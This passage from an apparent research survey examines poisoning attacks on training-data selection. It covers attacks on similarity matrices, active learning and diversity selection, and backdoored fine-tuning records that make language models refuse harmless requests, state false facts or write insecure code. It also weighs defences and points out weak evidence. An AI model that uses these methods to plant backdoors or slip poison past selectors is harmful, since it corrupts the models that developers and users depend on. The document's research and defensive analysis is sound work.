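The researchers tested the attack on real data and on synthetic clusters. They compared it with a general gradient method for min-max problems and, in some settings, with random changes of the same size. The main text describes the real data as samples of 50 images from CIFAR-10, but the appendix labels the ten scores behind the main averages as MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, so the real-data results below may be for films rather than images.

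The synthetic pools had five clusters of ten items. Items in different clusters had similarities of 0.05 to 0.12, and ordinary items in the same cluster had 0.44 to 0.56. Each cluster also had a main representative, with similarities of 0.76 to 0.81 to the other items, and a runner-up that was almost as good.

The table gives the average loss in summary value, measured with the original similarities, as a percentage of the value without an attack. A negative loss means the summaries improved.

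| Data | Budget | New attack | Gradient method | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | ℓ1, 2 | 0.09% | 0.03% | −0.09% |
| Real | ℓ2, 2 | 0.14% | 0.00% | −0.05% |
| Real | ℓ2, 5 | 0.14% | 0.00% | 0.37% |
| Real | ℓ∞, 0.1 | −0.26% | −0.08% | 0.02% |
| Synthetic | ℓ1, 2 | 3.9% | 3.9% | −0.02% |
| Synthetic | ℓ2, 5 | 27.1% | 22.3% | 3.4% |
| Synthetic | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 17.1% | 13.4% | – |
| Synthetic | ℓ∞, 0.5 | 17.8% | 7.6% | – |
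| Synthetic | ℓ∞, 0.7 | 27.4% | 36.5% | – |

On real data, the attack had almost no effect. The largest average loss it caused was about 0.14%, and with an ℓ2 budget of 5, random changes did more damage than the optimised ones. Under ℓ∞ budgets from 0.02 to 0.1, the attack slightly improved the summaries on average.

The shared matrix probably explains part of this weakness. Each real pool held its own sample of items, so a given matrix entry, such as row 3, column 17, generally referred to a different pair in each pool, and a change that hurt one summary could easily help another. The synthetic pools all had the same structure, so the same change could have a similar effect in all ten.

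The synthetic results also depend on large budgets. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 is about the size of the gap between a cluster's main representative and its ordinary items, so the attacker can make them look alike. A budget of 0.5 is enough to make an item from another cluster look like a member. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 rows come from a variant with a much weaker redundancy penalty, and the ℓ1 attack damaged only four of the ten summaries.

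The researchers report larger losses on images in a supplementary experiment, where the attack lowered the value of a different continuous objective by 5.9% to 6.9% on CIFAR-10. That objective treats each xᵢ as an importance score and does not limit how many images the selector can use, so it is less like choosing a training set of fixed size. The m(1 − 1/e) guarantee does not cover it either.

### Accuracy after the attack

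The researchers tested whether a worse summary makes worse training data by using each summary as the training set for a simple classifier, which gives each test item the label of the most similar item in the summary. On the synthetic clusters, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the new attack reduced accuracy from 100% to 82%, and the gradient method reduced it to 86%.

This accuracy adds little to the coverage figures because each cluster was one class, and the classifier could label a class correctly only if the summary contained one of its items. The share of clusters represented in the summaries fell to the same 82% and 86%. The new attack removed nine of fifty clusters across ten summaries of five clusters each.

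On MovieLens, where the classifier predicted a film's genre, the attack did not lower accuracy. Accuracy was 41.3% with the unattacked summaries, 41.8% under the ℓ1 attack, and 43.1% under the ℓ2 attack. Genre depends only loosely on the similarities that the selector tries to cover, so these small gains are probably noise.

### What the defence recovered

The defence worked best on the synthetic clusters with an ℓ∞ attack of 0.5, even though the developer had prepared only for changes of up to 0.02. It restored coverage and accuracy to 100% and recovered a little under half of the value the attack had removed from the summaries, or about 8% of the unattacked value.

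On unattacked data, the defended summaries scored about 1% higher than the ordinary ones. A defence usually lowers quality when there is no attack, so this gain suggests that the ordinary algorithm had not found the best summaries. Part of the apparent recovery may come from a better search.

The defence did badly in other settings. Against an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 2 on the synthetic clusters, it made the summaries worse than they were with no defence, by about 44% of their unattacked value. It also reduced their value by 24% when there was no attack. On MovieLens, the attacks did hardly any damage, and the defence changed the value under attack by between −2.2% and +0.1%. Genre accuracy with the defence was about 38% to 39%, slightly below that of the undefended summaries.

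The defence did better with the supplementary image objective, where it regained between 3.2% and 6.7% of the unattacked value, depending on the type of attack and the setup. In an example with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attacked summary contained only two of the originally selected images, while the defended summary contained eleven.

### Who could alter the similarities

An outside supplier cannot normally write to a developer's similarity matrix, but employees could, as could intruders who reach the stored embeddings and companies that compute the embeddings or run the database that holds them. Many of these attackers could also edit the final list of selected records, which would be simpler and more reliable. Changing the similarities makes sense mainly for someone who can reach the matrix but not the list, or who expects the developer to check the list more carefully than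 the matrix. The paper's threat model covers only systems in which an attacker can reach the matrix or the component that produces it.

A tampered public encoder is perhaps a more plausible route, because developers download encoders from strangers. But the attack computes its changes for particular pools, which an encoder's publisher would rarely know in advance. The publisher would need changes that work across many pools, and the real-data results suggest that such changes are hard to find.

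Suppliers who edit their own records can change only some of the similarities. A supplier with 5 of 50 records can affect 235 of the 1,225 pairs, or 19%, but cannot change the similarity between records that belong to others. Editing a record also changes all its similarities at once, and the results must be geometrically consistent. If records A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.95, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a similarity of at least about 0.80. Someone who edits the matrix directly can set the similarity between A and C to 0.3, but no real records could produce that combination. The researchers do not claim that small changes to the images could produce every matrix they allow.

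Adding records only gives the similarity matrix new rows and columns. Mualem, Elenberg and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of attack on image summaries in *Submodular Minimax Optimization*. Their attacker chose images from 2,000 candidates to add to a pool of 250 originals, and the selector then built its summary from the originals alone. The added images could therefore change what the summary had to cover but could not appear in it.

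Their experiment shows which optimisation methods lower the score most, but it does not measure how much worse the summaries became at covering the 250 original images. The score's coverage term counts the added images among those to be covered, and because no similarity is negative, an extra image can never lower that term. The score falls only because a separate term drops as the attacker adds more images.

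### What would have to hold for text

The mathematics is easy to apply to text. Mualem and colleagues used cosine similarities between text embeddings, with a similar redundancy penalty, to choose example dialogues for a language model's prompt. A developer would need to keep the similarities between 0 and 1, since cosines can be negative. The guarantee also weakens if an encoder gives even unrelated texts a high similarity. With λ = 1 and an average similarity of 0.7, m is only about 0.3 and the guaranteed share of the optimum is about 19%.

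The attack would matter only if the pipeline stored its similarities where an attacker could change them before selection. Pipelines that recompute similarities from the text when needed give an attacker less opportunity. The attack would also have to work at a much larger scale, because it optimised 2,500 entries in the main experiments, while the matrix for a large fine-tuning pool has billions. The text would also need to resemble the synthetic clusters, with a few clearly separate subjects that each depend on one or two representatives. A large corpus usually has many acceptable substitutes for any record, so excluding one may do little harm, as on the real data.

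An attacker who wanted to promote a poisoned record might need to alter the scores much less. In the worked example, 600 clean records in group A tie for first place under facility location. Suppose one of them were poisoned, with the same similarities as the rest. Raising two of its similarities from 0.95 to 0.96 would give it the largest marginal gain, so the selector would pick it first. The summary would cover the original data as well as before, so none of the researchers' measures of damage would detect the attack. Exact ties are rare in real text, but near-ties among similar documents are probably common. The experiments contained no poisoned records, so they did not measure a survival rate or enrichment factor for this kind of attack.

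## Getting poisoned examples chosen for labelling: an attack on active learning

Active learning is a way to save money on human labelling. A developer has a small labelled dataset and a large pool of unlabelled examples, and can pay people to label only some of them. The developer trains a model on the labelled data, scores every unlabelled example with a formula called an acquisition function, and sends the best-scoring batch to the labellers. The developer then trains the model on the new labels too, and repeats the cycle until the budget runs out. The acquisition function is the selector here, so an attacker who wants a poisoned record in the training data has to make that record score well.

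### Uncertainty as a target

The most common acquisition functions measure how unsure the model is. A classifier gives each class k a probability pₖ, and entropy sampling picks the examples with the highest value of

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ,

which is largest when all classes are equally likely. Least-confidence sampling picks the examples whose most likely class has the lowest probability. Margin sampling picks those with the smallest gap between the two most likely classes. Suppose a model rates one photograph 50% cat, 45% dog and 5% bird, and another 40%, 30% and 30%. Margin sampling prefers the first photograph, while entropy and least confidence prefer the second.

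These functions score each record on its own, and they are vulnerable because a classifier is least sure near its decision boundary, where it switches from one class to another. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) point out in their review of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, that active learning will often pick poisoned examples planted near this boundary.

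Brad Miller, Alex Kantchelian and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in 2014, but it seems to have relied on labellers making mistakes. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, found that the attack does damage even when the labels are correct. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten fives from sixes and let the attacker plant one image on the classifier's current boundary before each query. Uncertainty sampling chose the planted image every time, and went from the best of their selection strategies to the worst under attack. In a simpler two-dimensional test, however, accuracy recovered after about 15 queries, because labelled points near the boundary eventually help the classifier to place it.

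That attacker had to know the boundary at every step. The attack in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021) requires much less knowledge. It targets a common setup in which a public neural network turns images into lists of features and the developer trains only a small classifier on those features. The attacker knows the public network but not the classifier or the acquisition function. Müller and Böttinger slightly altered 500 images of different things so that all had almost the same features. Labellers would give these images different, correct labels, but the classifier could not tell them apart, so it stayed uncertain about them.

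On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, entropy sampling used all 500 of its queries on the 500 poisoned images, although clean images outnumbered them by about eight to one. Accuracy was 35%, compared with 86% without the attack. When the classifier had one more layer, entropy sampling selected 86% of the poisoned images and accuracy was 70%.

### How ALA works

In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025), Zhi, Wang and colleagues present ALA, an attack that uses uncertainty to plant a backdoor. They call it the first framework to exploit the acquisition function for poisoning, but Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, in *Double-Cross Attacks* (2021), had already designed backdoor triggers to get examples selected by margin sampling.

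ALA attacks a working classifier that its developer is adapting to new kinds of images. The attacker has the model's parameters and can alter some of the incoming images before they enter the pool, but cannot change the labels or the original training data. The attacker wants the model to assign any image with the trigger to one target class.

The attacker starts with images that belong to the target class and that the model is already uncertain about. Adding the trigger might make the model more confident, so ALA searches for small changes in noise, blur and brightness that keep it uncertain about the triggered image. It runs up to 15 passes and keeps the version with the highest entropy. If the selector picks the image, a labeller labels it correctly, and the model learns to associate the trigger with the target class.

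Zhi and colleagues used two existing triggers. SIG lays a faint wave pattern over the whole image, while CL combines a small, inconspicuous mark with slight distortions of the image. They tested both on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They built the pool by distorting ordinary test images until the classifier got them wrong. They poisoned 0.5% or 1.0% of the pool and ran ten rounds of selection, each taking 1% of the pool. They used each class in turn as the target and averaged the results.

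### Selection rates and attack success

The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with the SIG trigger and a 0.5% poisoning rate. In each cell, the figure before the arrow is for poison without the search, and the figure after it is for poison after 15 passes.

| Acquisition function | Survival rate, first round | Survival rate, all ten rounds | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.6% → 0.8% | 7.6% → 8.6% | 14.6% → 16.4% |
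| Margin | 4.6% → 32.4% | 14.6% → 35.5% | 21.0% → 30.0% |
| Entropy | 23.8% → 89.4% | 29.1% → 89.4% | 29.7% → 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 23.8% → 95.8% | 28.5% → 95.8% | 27.1% → 48.2% |

Under least confidence, the enrichment factor in the first round was 95.8, close to the maximum of 100 for a batch that takes 1% of the pool. The pool held 10,000 images, 50 of them poisoned, and about 48 of the first 100 images sent for labelling were poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 1.0%, the survival rate fell to 82%, but the number of poisoned images in the first 100 rose to about 82.

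Margin sampling resisted the attack better, probably because ALA maximises entropy. As the cat and dog example shows, a model can be unsure overall without a near-tie between its top two classes. An attacker who optimised for margin might do better, so the lower figure is only weak evidence that margin sampling is safer.

The highest attack success rate, 94%, comes from SVHN with the SIG trigger and a poisoning rate of 1.0%. It is weak evidence about the effect of selection, because the backdoor already worked 75% to 84% of the time when the developer chose images at random. The CIFAR-10 result is better evidence, since least confidence roughly tripled the success rate, from 16% to 48%. On Fashion-MNIST with SIG at 1.0%, the success rate rose from 22% to 35%.

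Selecting the poisoned examples was also not enough for the attack to succeed if the trigger was weak. On SVHN, the CL trigger had a success rate of about 10% under every acquisition function, and forcing all the poison into the first batch did not raise it. SVHN has ten classes, so a trigger with no effect would also have a success rate of roughly 10% if the test included images from the target class.

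The selection figures for SVHN at 0.5% may be unreliable. The paper lists the same survival rates for both triggers, to the decimal place, which looks like a copying error.

### Why correct labels do not help

Labellers give the poisoned images correct labels in these attacks, because a truck with a faint pattern over it is still a truck. Checking the labels for mistakes would therefore not reveal the attack, and neither would monitoring accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 test in the table, accuracy on clean images from the pool was 56.6% under least confidence with optimised poison, compared with 55.0% in a run without poison.

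Zhi and colleagues say that human annotators would not detect the attack, but they used the datasets' own labels and did not show the images to any annotators. In 2020, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues submitted 1,000 images, 210 of them with triggers, to human workers through Amazon's SageMaker labelling service and collected three labels for each. The workers gave the label the attacker wanted for 98.1% of the triggered images and the correct label for 99.1% of the clean ones. The instructions did not warn them about tampering, so the test measured ordinary labelling, not inspection by people trained to spot tampering.

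A developer might still notice the poison by looking at the whole batch. All of ALA's poisoned images belong to one class, so in the CIFAR-10 example that class would make up about half or more of the first 100 labels. Uncertain images can cluster in one class without an attack, but a skew that large would justify a closer look. The attacker could reduce the skew by planting fewer images, but this would weaken the backdoor somewhat.

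### Repeated rounds

Nearly all of ALA's success in getting poison selected came in the first round. Under the uncertainty-based functions, the survival rate rose by less than 2.9 percentage points on average over the next nine rounds. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the first retraining moves the decision boundary, so poison designed for the old model no longer scores as uncertain under the new one.

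In the least-confidence test on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 43.7% of the time after the first round and 48.2% after the tenth, even though almost all the images the developer added in between were clean. The developer kept every labelled image in the training set, so the model continued to learn from the poisoned images added early on.

Repeated rounds help an attacker more when the attacker can add new poisoned examples in each one. In one test by Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, where the model trained on each new image only once, two rounds of 256 triggered images produced a stronger backdoor than a single round of 512.

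### Would the attack work against diversity selection?

Zhi and colleagues did not test any acquisition function that uses diversity. They name distance-based and hybrid functions as possible future targets and suggest that attacking them would need a different way to choose and optimise poison. The other experiments described here did not test a diversity rule either.

An attacker who can calculate how a selector scores records can search for harmless-looking changes that raise a record's score, and correct labels will not stop the attack. This idea also applies to diversity-based selection, but the numbers do not, because they depend on scoring each record separately. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026), a paper on finding rare documents, describes Core-Set, a distance-based rule that runs k-center greedy with the labelled data as its starting set and ignores the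 model's predicted probabilities.

An uncertain image has no particular advantage under Core-Set, because it may lie between two familiar classes, close to labelled images of both. Müller and Böttinger's 500 images would do especially badly, because k-center greedy suppresses near-copies. ALA optimises each image separately, so if its search maximised distance instead of entropy, many of the images might end up in the same remote place. Selecting one would then make the others less likely to be selected.

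Diversity selection may be easier to attack in one respect, because anyone who runs a public encoder gets the same distances from it. Müller and Böttinger showed that an attacker needs only to know a public network to move images to a chosen point in its feature space. The attack is harder against Core-Set, which usually measures distance in the developer's own classifier. Images that confuse one model, by contrast, often don't confuse another. When Zhi and colleagues designed their poison on a different model from the one used for selection, the selection rate fell to about the level of random choice, even if the two models differed only in their random starting values.

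Hybrid rules lie somewhere in between. BADGE, from *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (2019), represents each example by the gradient of the model's loss with respect to its final layer, treating the model's own best guess as the correct label. It then picks a spread-out set of these gradients. For an example with final-layer features h, predicted probabilities p and best guess c, the length of the gradient for the layer's weights is

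‖p − e_c‖ · ‖h‖,

where e_c has a 1 for class c and 0 for every other class. With ten equally likely classes, the first factor is about 0.95. If the model is 99% sure of one class and gives another the remaining 1%, it is about 0.014. An uncertain example can therefore have a gradient almost 70 times as long, which helps it to stand apart from confident examples.

ALA's poison would keep some of this advantage, but similar images with the same predicted class would have similar gradients, so BADGE would be unlikely to select many of them. When the model is almost evenly split between classes, though, a tiny change to an image can switch its predicted class and change its gradient a lot. BADGE might then select several near-copies, where a purely distance-based rule would select one. Müller and Böttinger's images would do worse because they were designed to have features of zero. If the final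 layer takes those features directly as input, h is zero and so is the gradient.

Developers have practical reasons to prefer a hybrid. In the BADGE experiments, margin sampling did well with batches of 100 or 1,000 but got worse with batches of 10,000, where BADGE and Core-Set were among the best methods.

The closest equivalent for language models is choosing which prompts to send to people for expensive written answers. As in the image attacks, an attacker could supply the prompts but not the answers. But rewording a prompt to confuse the model might also change the prompt's meaning.

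### Defences

Zhi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training the model to be less overconfident, looking for anomalies among the selected images, and combining or randomly switching between acquisition functions.

Miller, Hu and colleagues tested a form of random switching in 2017. With probability p, their selector chose the example it expected to improve the classifier most, and otherwise it used uncertainty sampling. On the handwritten digits, error under attack fell steadily as p rose from 0.25 to 0.75, and the mixtures did about equally well without an attack. But the attacker always planted the image with the lowest expected benefit, which the first rule avoids. An attacker who knew about the mixture could plant images that score reasonably well on both rules.

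Switching is simple, but it might work fairly well against ALA. Most of ALA's poison is chosen in the first round or not at all, so a developer who picked the first batch at random would admit only about 1% of it. Retraining might then make the rest look less uncertain, and so less likely to be chosen later. Nobody appears to have tested this, and an attacker who could add new poison in each round would get around it.

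Müller and Böttinger found that retraining the public network along with the classifier eliminated the effect of their attack. But retraining needs many labelled examples, which a developer does not have at the start, when the attack does its damage. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tried training the model to resist small changes to its inputs. On CIFAR-10, this cut the backdoor's success rate from over 60% to between 15% and 23%, depending on the strength of the trigger.

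They also warn that filtering out anomalies works against the purpose of active learning, much as deleting isolated records works against diversity selection.

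## Attackers who choose varied poison

An attacker who can plant only a few records has much the same reason to want variety as a developer does. If the poisoned records resemble each other, the model learns nearly the same thing from each, and a diversity selector or near-duplicate filter may discard most of them. There is good evidence that variety can make poison stronger, but that doesn't establish whether it also helps poison survive selection.

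### Spreading poison over more tasks

In an early study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on instructions for 756 tasks, such as summarising and answering questions. They planted examples that taught the models to fail whenever a chosen phrase appeared, then tested them on 119 other tasks.

They kept the total at 756 poisoned examples and found that spreading them across more tasks made the attack stronger and more reliable. With all the poison in two tasks, inserting the phrase lowered scores by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points for a model without poison. With 18 poisoned tasks, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points between training runs. With 36, it ranged from 42.9 to 46.0, although each task held only about 21 poisoned examples instead of 378.

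Wan and colleagues picked the tasks at random, without using a measure of similarity. They also wanted the failure to carry over to unfamiliar tasks, so an attacker targeting only one kind of request might gain less from spreading the poison.

### One poisoned image per cluster

*Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents DFCS, an explicit rule for choosing varied poison. The attacker can alter and relabel a small number of images, B, in a published dataset. The attacker runs a public encoder over every image outside the target class and groups the embeddings into B clusters. The attacker then adds the trigger to the image nearest the centre of each cluster and gives it the target label. The rule uses no information about the trigger or the victim's model, and running it on CIFAR-10 took 21 seconds.

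DFCS tries to minimise the average squared distance from each of the n candidate images to its nearest chosen image:

Δ(S) = (1/n) Σᵢ min { ‖hᵢ − hₛ‖² : s ∈ S }

The embeddings h have length 1, so Δ(S) = 2 − 2F(S)/n, where F is the facility location objective with cosine similarity. The attacker therefore approximately maximises the same objective that many developers use to select training data.

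The table shows how often triggered images got the target label. The patch trigger covers a small part of the image, while the overlay covers all of it.

| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned images | Random choice | Best rival method | DFCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 20 (0.04%) | 81.2% | 91.1% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10, overlay | 20 (0.04%) | 87.3% | 93.7% | 96.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, patch | 150 (0.15%) | 83.8% | 91.1% | 93.8% |
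| Tiny-ImageNet, overlay | 100 (0.10%) | 93.3% | 94.4% | 98.2% |
| Imagenette, patch | 23 (0.25%) | 68.3% | 87.4% | 96.1% |
| Imagenette, overlay | 94 (1.00%) | 86.3% | 92.6% | 95.0% |

DFCS averaged 96.3%, which is on average 4.6 points above the best rival in each setting and about 13 points above random choice. Most rivals score each image on its own. One rival, PFS, adds some random variety, and it was the best rival on CIFAR-10 with the overlay. Excluding PFS raises the average lead to about 4.8 points.

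Variety seems to explain less of this gain than the choice of typical images. In the CIFAR-10 patch test, success was 11.0 points lower than with DFCS when Yang and colleagues drew images at random in the same class proportions, and 7.4 points lower when they took a random image from each DFCS cluster. Spreading the images over the clusters thus added about 3.6 points, and picking the most central image in each cluster added the other 7.4.

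Choosing images by k-center did much worse, with a success rate of about 51% compared with 81% for random choice. The researchers suggest that k-center spends scarce places on sparsely populated regions. Their analysis of a small training step points the same way. It compares the average effect of poisoning every candidate with the average effect of poisoning only the chosen ones, and bounds the difference by

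ηL√Δ(S) + ηM Σₛ |wₛ − 1/B|.

Here wₛ is the share of candidates whose nearest chosen image is s, η is the scale of the training step, L bounds how quickly the effect changes between similar images, and M bounds its size. The second term grows when an image that represents very few others counts as much in training as one that represents thousands.

This result could be a problem for an attacker facing a k-center selector. The selector favors isolated records, as in the worked example, but those records may also make weaker poison. The evidence comes from only one experiment, on images, and its results varied a lot between runs.

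### Why strong records can make a weak set

The choice of which records to poison also matters for language models. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B with three backdoors, which made it refuse harmless requests, output a destructive command or agree to harmful requests. The success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which records they poisoned, with the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned records held fixed.

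Attackers usually estimate how much each record would help by itself, often from its gradient, and take the highest-scoring ones. This assumes that the records' contributions simply add up. Muhamed and colleagues instead write the strength of a set as

R(S) = c + Σᵢ aᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ bᵢⱼ + …,

where the sums run over the records and pairs of records in S. Individual scores can capture only the aᵢ terms, however accurate they are. The value of bᵢⱼ is negative when two records are redundant and positive when they reinforce each other.

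In a small-scale test of a refusal backdoor, with four poisoned records and 200 clean ones, the four records that worked best individually succeeded 49% of the time. A set built one record at a time, testing every possible addition at each step, reached 76%. Four copies of the best single record achieved 0%. An attacker with hundreds of documents, roughly the number a simple backdoor needed in pretraining at every model size, might depend less on choosing each one well.

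The set that reached a 76% success rate had a rate of 0% with two records and 33% with three. The gain from adding a record grew as the set got larger, so attack success is not submodular and the usual guarantee for greedy selection does not apply.

Searching a larger pool for high-scoring records can even weaken the attack. On a smaller model, SmolLM-360M, enlarging the pool of candidates from 900 to 50,000 raised the TRAK scores, which estimate each record's influence from gradients, but lowered the success rate from 36% to 16%.

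### A diversity penalty and learning from whole sets

A simple remedy is to penalise similarity. At each step, the attacker adds the record with the highest value of

α sᵢ − (1 − α) max { cos(gᵢ, gⱼ) : j ∈ S },

where sᵢ is the record's TRAK score, gᵢ is its gradient, S is the set so far and α sets the balance between score and variety.

Muhamed and colleagues tested this in larger experiments with nine poisoned records and about 900 clean ones. The penalty reached 76% on the refusal backdoor and 49% on the command backdoor. Greedy TRAK, which already discounts repeated gradient directions, reached 48% and 43% without the penalty. The comparison gives the penalty an advantage, because its figures are the best from a range of penalty weights and pool sizes.

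The paper's own method, SAILS, learns from the performance of whole poison sets. The attacker fine-tunes the model on several hundred random sets and measures how well each one works. A small language model then learns to predict a set's strength from its text and ranks many more candidate sets. The attacker tests only a shortlist of these by fine-tuning.

In the larger experiments, SAILS reached 80% on refusal and 69% on the command backdoor. The diversity penalty came within 4 points of SAILS on one of these backdoors but was 20 points behind on the other. On the third backdoor, SAILS reached 58%, barely above greedy TRAK's 56%.

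The paper's headline gain of 30 points over individual scoring is also somewhat misleading, because SAILS used 1,500 fine-tuning runs and its rivals used 10. When each method had 1,500 runs in the small-scale tests, SAILS averaged 77% and the strongest scoring method averaged 56%. Keeping the best of 1,500 random sets also averaged 56%, so scoring records individually was no better on average than random search with the same number of runs.

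The strongest poison sets were often varied. Of the sets built one record at a time for the refusal backdoor, the best covered astronomy, literature, linguistics and current events. But the researchers say variety alone does not explain the differences between sets, and the effective records also tended to be open-ended requests with long expected answers.

To use SAILS, an attacker must be able to fine-tune the victim's model, or a similar one, hundreds of times. The researchers estimate that the computing costs about $75 to $150. They also ran the attack on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, through a commercial fine-tuning service. With two poisoned records and 200 clean ones, SAILS reached 72%, compared with 46% for the best of 200 random sets. Sets chosen for LLaMA-3-8B beat random sets on six of nine other models for two of the backdoors and on four of nine for the third.

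Attackers can vary the trigger too. *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!* (He, Jiang and colleagues) describes BrieFool, an attack triggered by a kind of request, such as asking for a short answer. BrieFool uses k-center greedy to choose varied wordings of that request. With 5% of the data poisoned, it worked 92.9% of the time on GPT-3.5-turbo, compared with 45.3% for the better of two earlier attacks. The researchers did not test it without the k-center step, so we don't know how much the variety contributed.

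### The cost of spreading poison out

Variety may also weaken some attacks. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a defence that looks for images similar to known poison. An expert first verifies a few training images, by default 20 clean ones and 2 poisoned ones. The defence then gives every other image i a score of

ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ s(i, j)) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ s(i, j)),

where the sums run over the verified images, gⱼ is 1 for poison and 0 for clean images, and τ controls how strongly the closest matches count. It removes any image with a score of at least 0.5.

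SAGE was tested on CIFAR-10 against attacks designed to make the model misclassify one particular test image. It found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average, removed fewer than 1,000 images in total and cut the attacks' success rate to 5% or less. SAGE depends on the poisoned images resembling each other. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make them more varied, but argue that each one would then be less effective. They leave testing this to future work.

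Their argument doesn't necessarily conflict with the DFCS results, because the trade-off probably depends on the attack. Two of the three single-image attacks in their tests place poison on or around the target in the embedding space, so moving the poisoned images apart could easily weaken those attacks. Backdoor records share a trigger, and varying everything else may help the model learn to respond to that trigger in new contexts. SAGE was less effective against four backdoor attacks, which still worked 13% to 46% of the time, but the poison in those attacks wasn't chosen for variety either.

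### Would varied poison survive selection?

None of these five papers describes a test of varied poison against a diversity selector or near-duplicate removal. Wan and colleagues filtered out examples with a high training loss, Yang and colleagues used three backdoor detectors, and He and colleagues tried random filtering, paraphrasing, a check for unnatural text and further safety training. Muhamed and colleagues tested no active defences. The five papers' results show what poison does once it is in the training data, so it is still only a hypothesis that varied poison survives selection better.

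The closest test is a comparison in the *SAGE* paper with EPIC, a coreset method that drops examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest. EPIC does not select for diversity, and the poison was not chosen to be varied. In one attack, EPIC removed 481 of 500 poisoned images, which implies an enrichment factor of about 0.05. In another, it removed only 60 while discarding 40% of the dataset, which implies a factor of about 1.5. The second attack still succeeded in only 5% of trials, down from 95% without a defence, so the number of surviving poisoned images does not fully explain the outcome.

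Varied poison might survive selection less often than its variety suggests, because the developer's encoder can place records close together when they share a payload. In the refusal backdoor, for example, every poisoned record contains the same trigger sentence and the same short answer, even if the questions cover different subjects. Records with different gradients can also have similar text embeddings.

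The type of selector also matters, because DFCS poisons typical images, which facility location tends to pick early and k-center tends to pick late. The trigger could also move the images' embeddings. A selector that works within each class would compare a relabelled image with others in its new class, where it might look isolated.

The attack might fail even if most of the poisoned records survive selection. Removing the last record from the four-record refusal set would cut its success rate from 76% to 33%. A selector also changes the clean data, and when Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data without changing the poison, the success rate fell to 0% in their standard training setup. It still reached 71% in some runs with mini-batches, the more usual way to train. A direct test would therefore need to put equal numbers of varied and similar poisoned records through the same selector,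 train on the selected data, and measure both survival and attack success.

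## Fine-tuning records shaped to be selected: two experiments on language models

Two papers from 2026 test the whole attack on text, in which an attacker writes poisoned records with a selector in mind, the selector chooses part of the pool, and a model trains on the result. In both papers, the selector kept nearly all of the most successful poison, which then changed the model's behaviour. The selectors mostly score each record on its own, so only some of the findings apply to diversity selection.

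### Submitting the best of several versions

Ren and colleagues studied a malicious supplier who contributes instructions and answers to a developer's fine-tuning pool. For each harmful record, the supplier writes several versions that carry the same harm and imitate the style of records the selector ranks highly. The supplier then scores the versions with a copy of the selector and submits the highest-ranked one. This takes a single pass and involves no training.

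In the experiments, some poisoned records taught the model to refuse harmless requests, some taught it false facts, and some taught it to write insecure code. The insecure code had one of three well-known weaknesses: it let outsiders run their own commands, failed to check the identity of the server it connected to, or loaded untrusted data unsafely.

The six selectors use different criteria for a valuable record. LESS and BIDS estimate how much a record would influence what the model learns. IFD measures how hard the answer is for a language model to predict. DEITA multiplies a complexity score by a quality score, AlpaGasus uses a language model to grade the record, and InsTag uses tags that describe the request in each instruction.

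In the main tests, the clean records came from Alpaca-GPT4, a public set of instructions with answers from GPT-4. Poisoned records made up about 9% to 10% of the pool. The developer kept the top-scoring 15% of the pool and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B or Qwen3-32B on those records.

### From counts to the enrichment factor

Let S_p be the survival rate of the poisoned records and S_c the share of clean records that the selector keeps. The pool holds m poisoned records and N − m clean ones, so the number of selected records is

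k = m S_p + (N − m) S_c.

Dividing by N gives the budget as a fraction, b = r S_p + (1 − r) S_c. The enrichment factor is the survival rate divided by b, so

E = S_p / b = S_p / (r S_p + (1 − r) S_c).

In the insecure-code test, DEITA selected 223 records from a pool of 1,488, of which 93 were poisoned (r = 6.25%). It selected all 93 poisoned records, so S_p is 1. It also selected 130 of the 1,395 clean records, so S_c is 9.3%. The denominator of E is therefore 0.0625 + 0.9375 × 0.0932, or about 0.15, and E is 6.67, the highest value possible for a selector that keeps 15% of the pool. Poisoned records made up 42% of the selected set, compared with 6% of the pool.

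When poison is rare, E is close to the ratio S_p/S_c. Here that ratio is 10.7, well above the ceiling, because poisoned records take so many places that fewer are left for clean ones. Ren and colleagues found the approximation was off by a median of 22% at their usual poisoning rates, so they used the exact formula.

The formula can't predict the counts because it restates them, so the paper offers a diagnostic that a developer can run after scoring the pool but before training. The developer finds the score that would separate the top 15% of clean records from the rest, then measures what share of known poison scores above it. The share was at least 59.6% for three pairs of selector and harm that concentrated poison, and at most 0.8% for three that diluted it. Six pairs are too few to establish a reliable threshold. The diagnostic also requires labelled examples of the poison, so it can't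 detect an unknown attack.

### Selectors that fail on different harms

The table gives the enrichment factor with a 15% budget. A dash marks a pair for which the paper's text gives no figure.

| Selector | Refusing harmless requests | False facts | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | 6.07 | 3.63 | 0 |
| DEITA | 0.93 | 3.59 | 6.67 |
| LESS | 5.18 | 0.09 | – |
| AlpaGasus | – | 0.17 | – |

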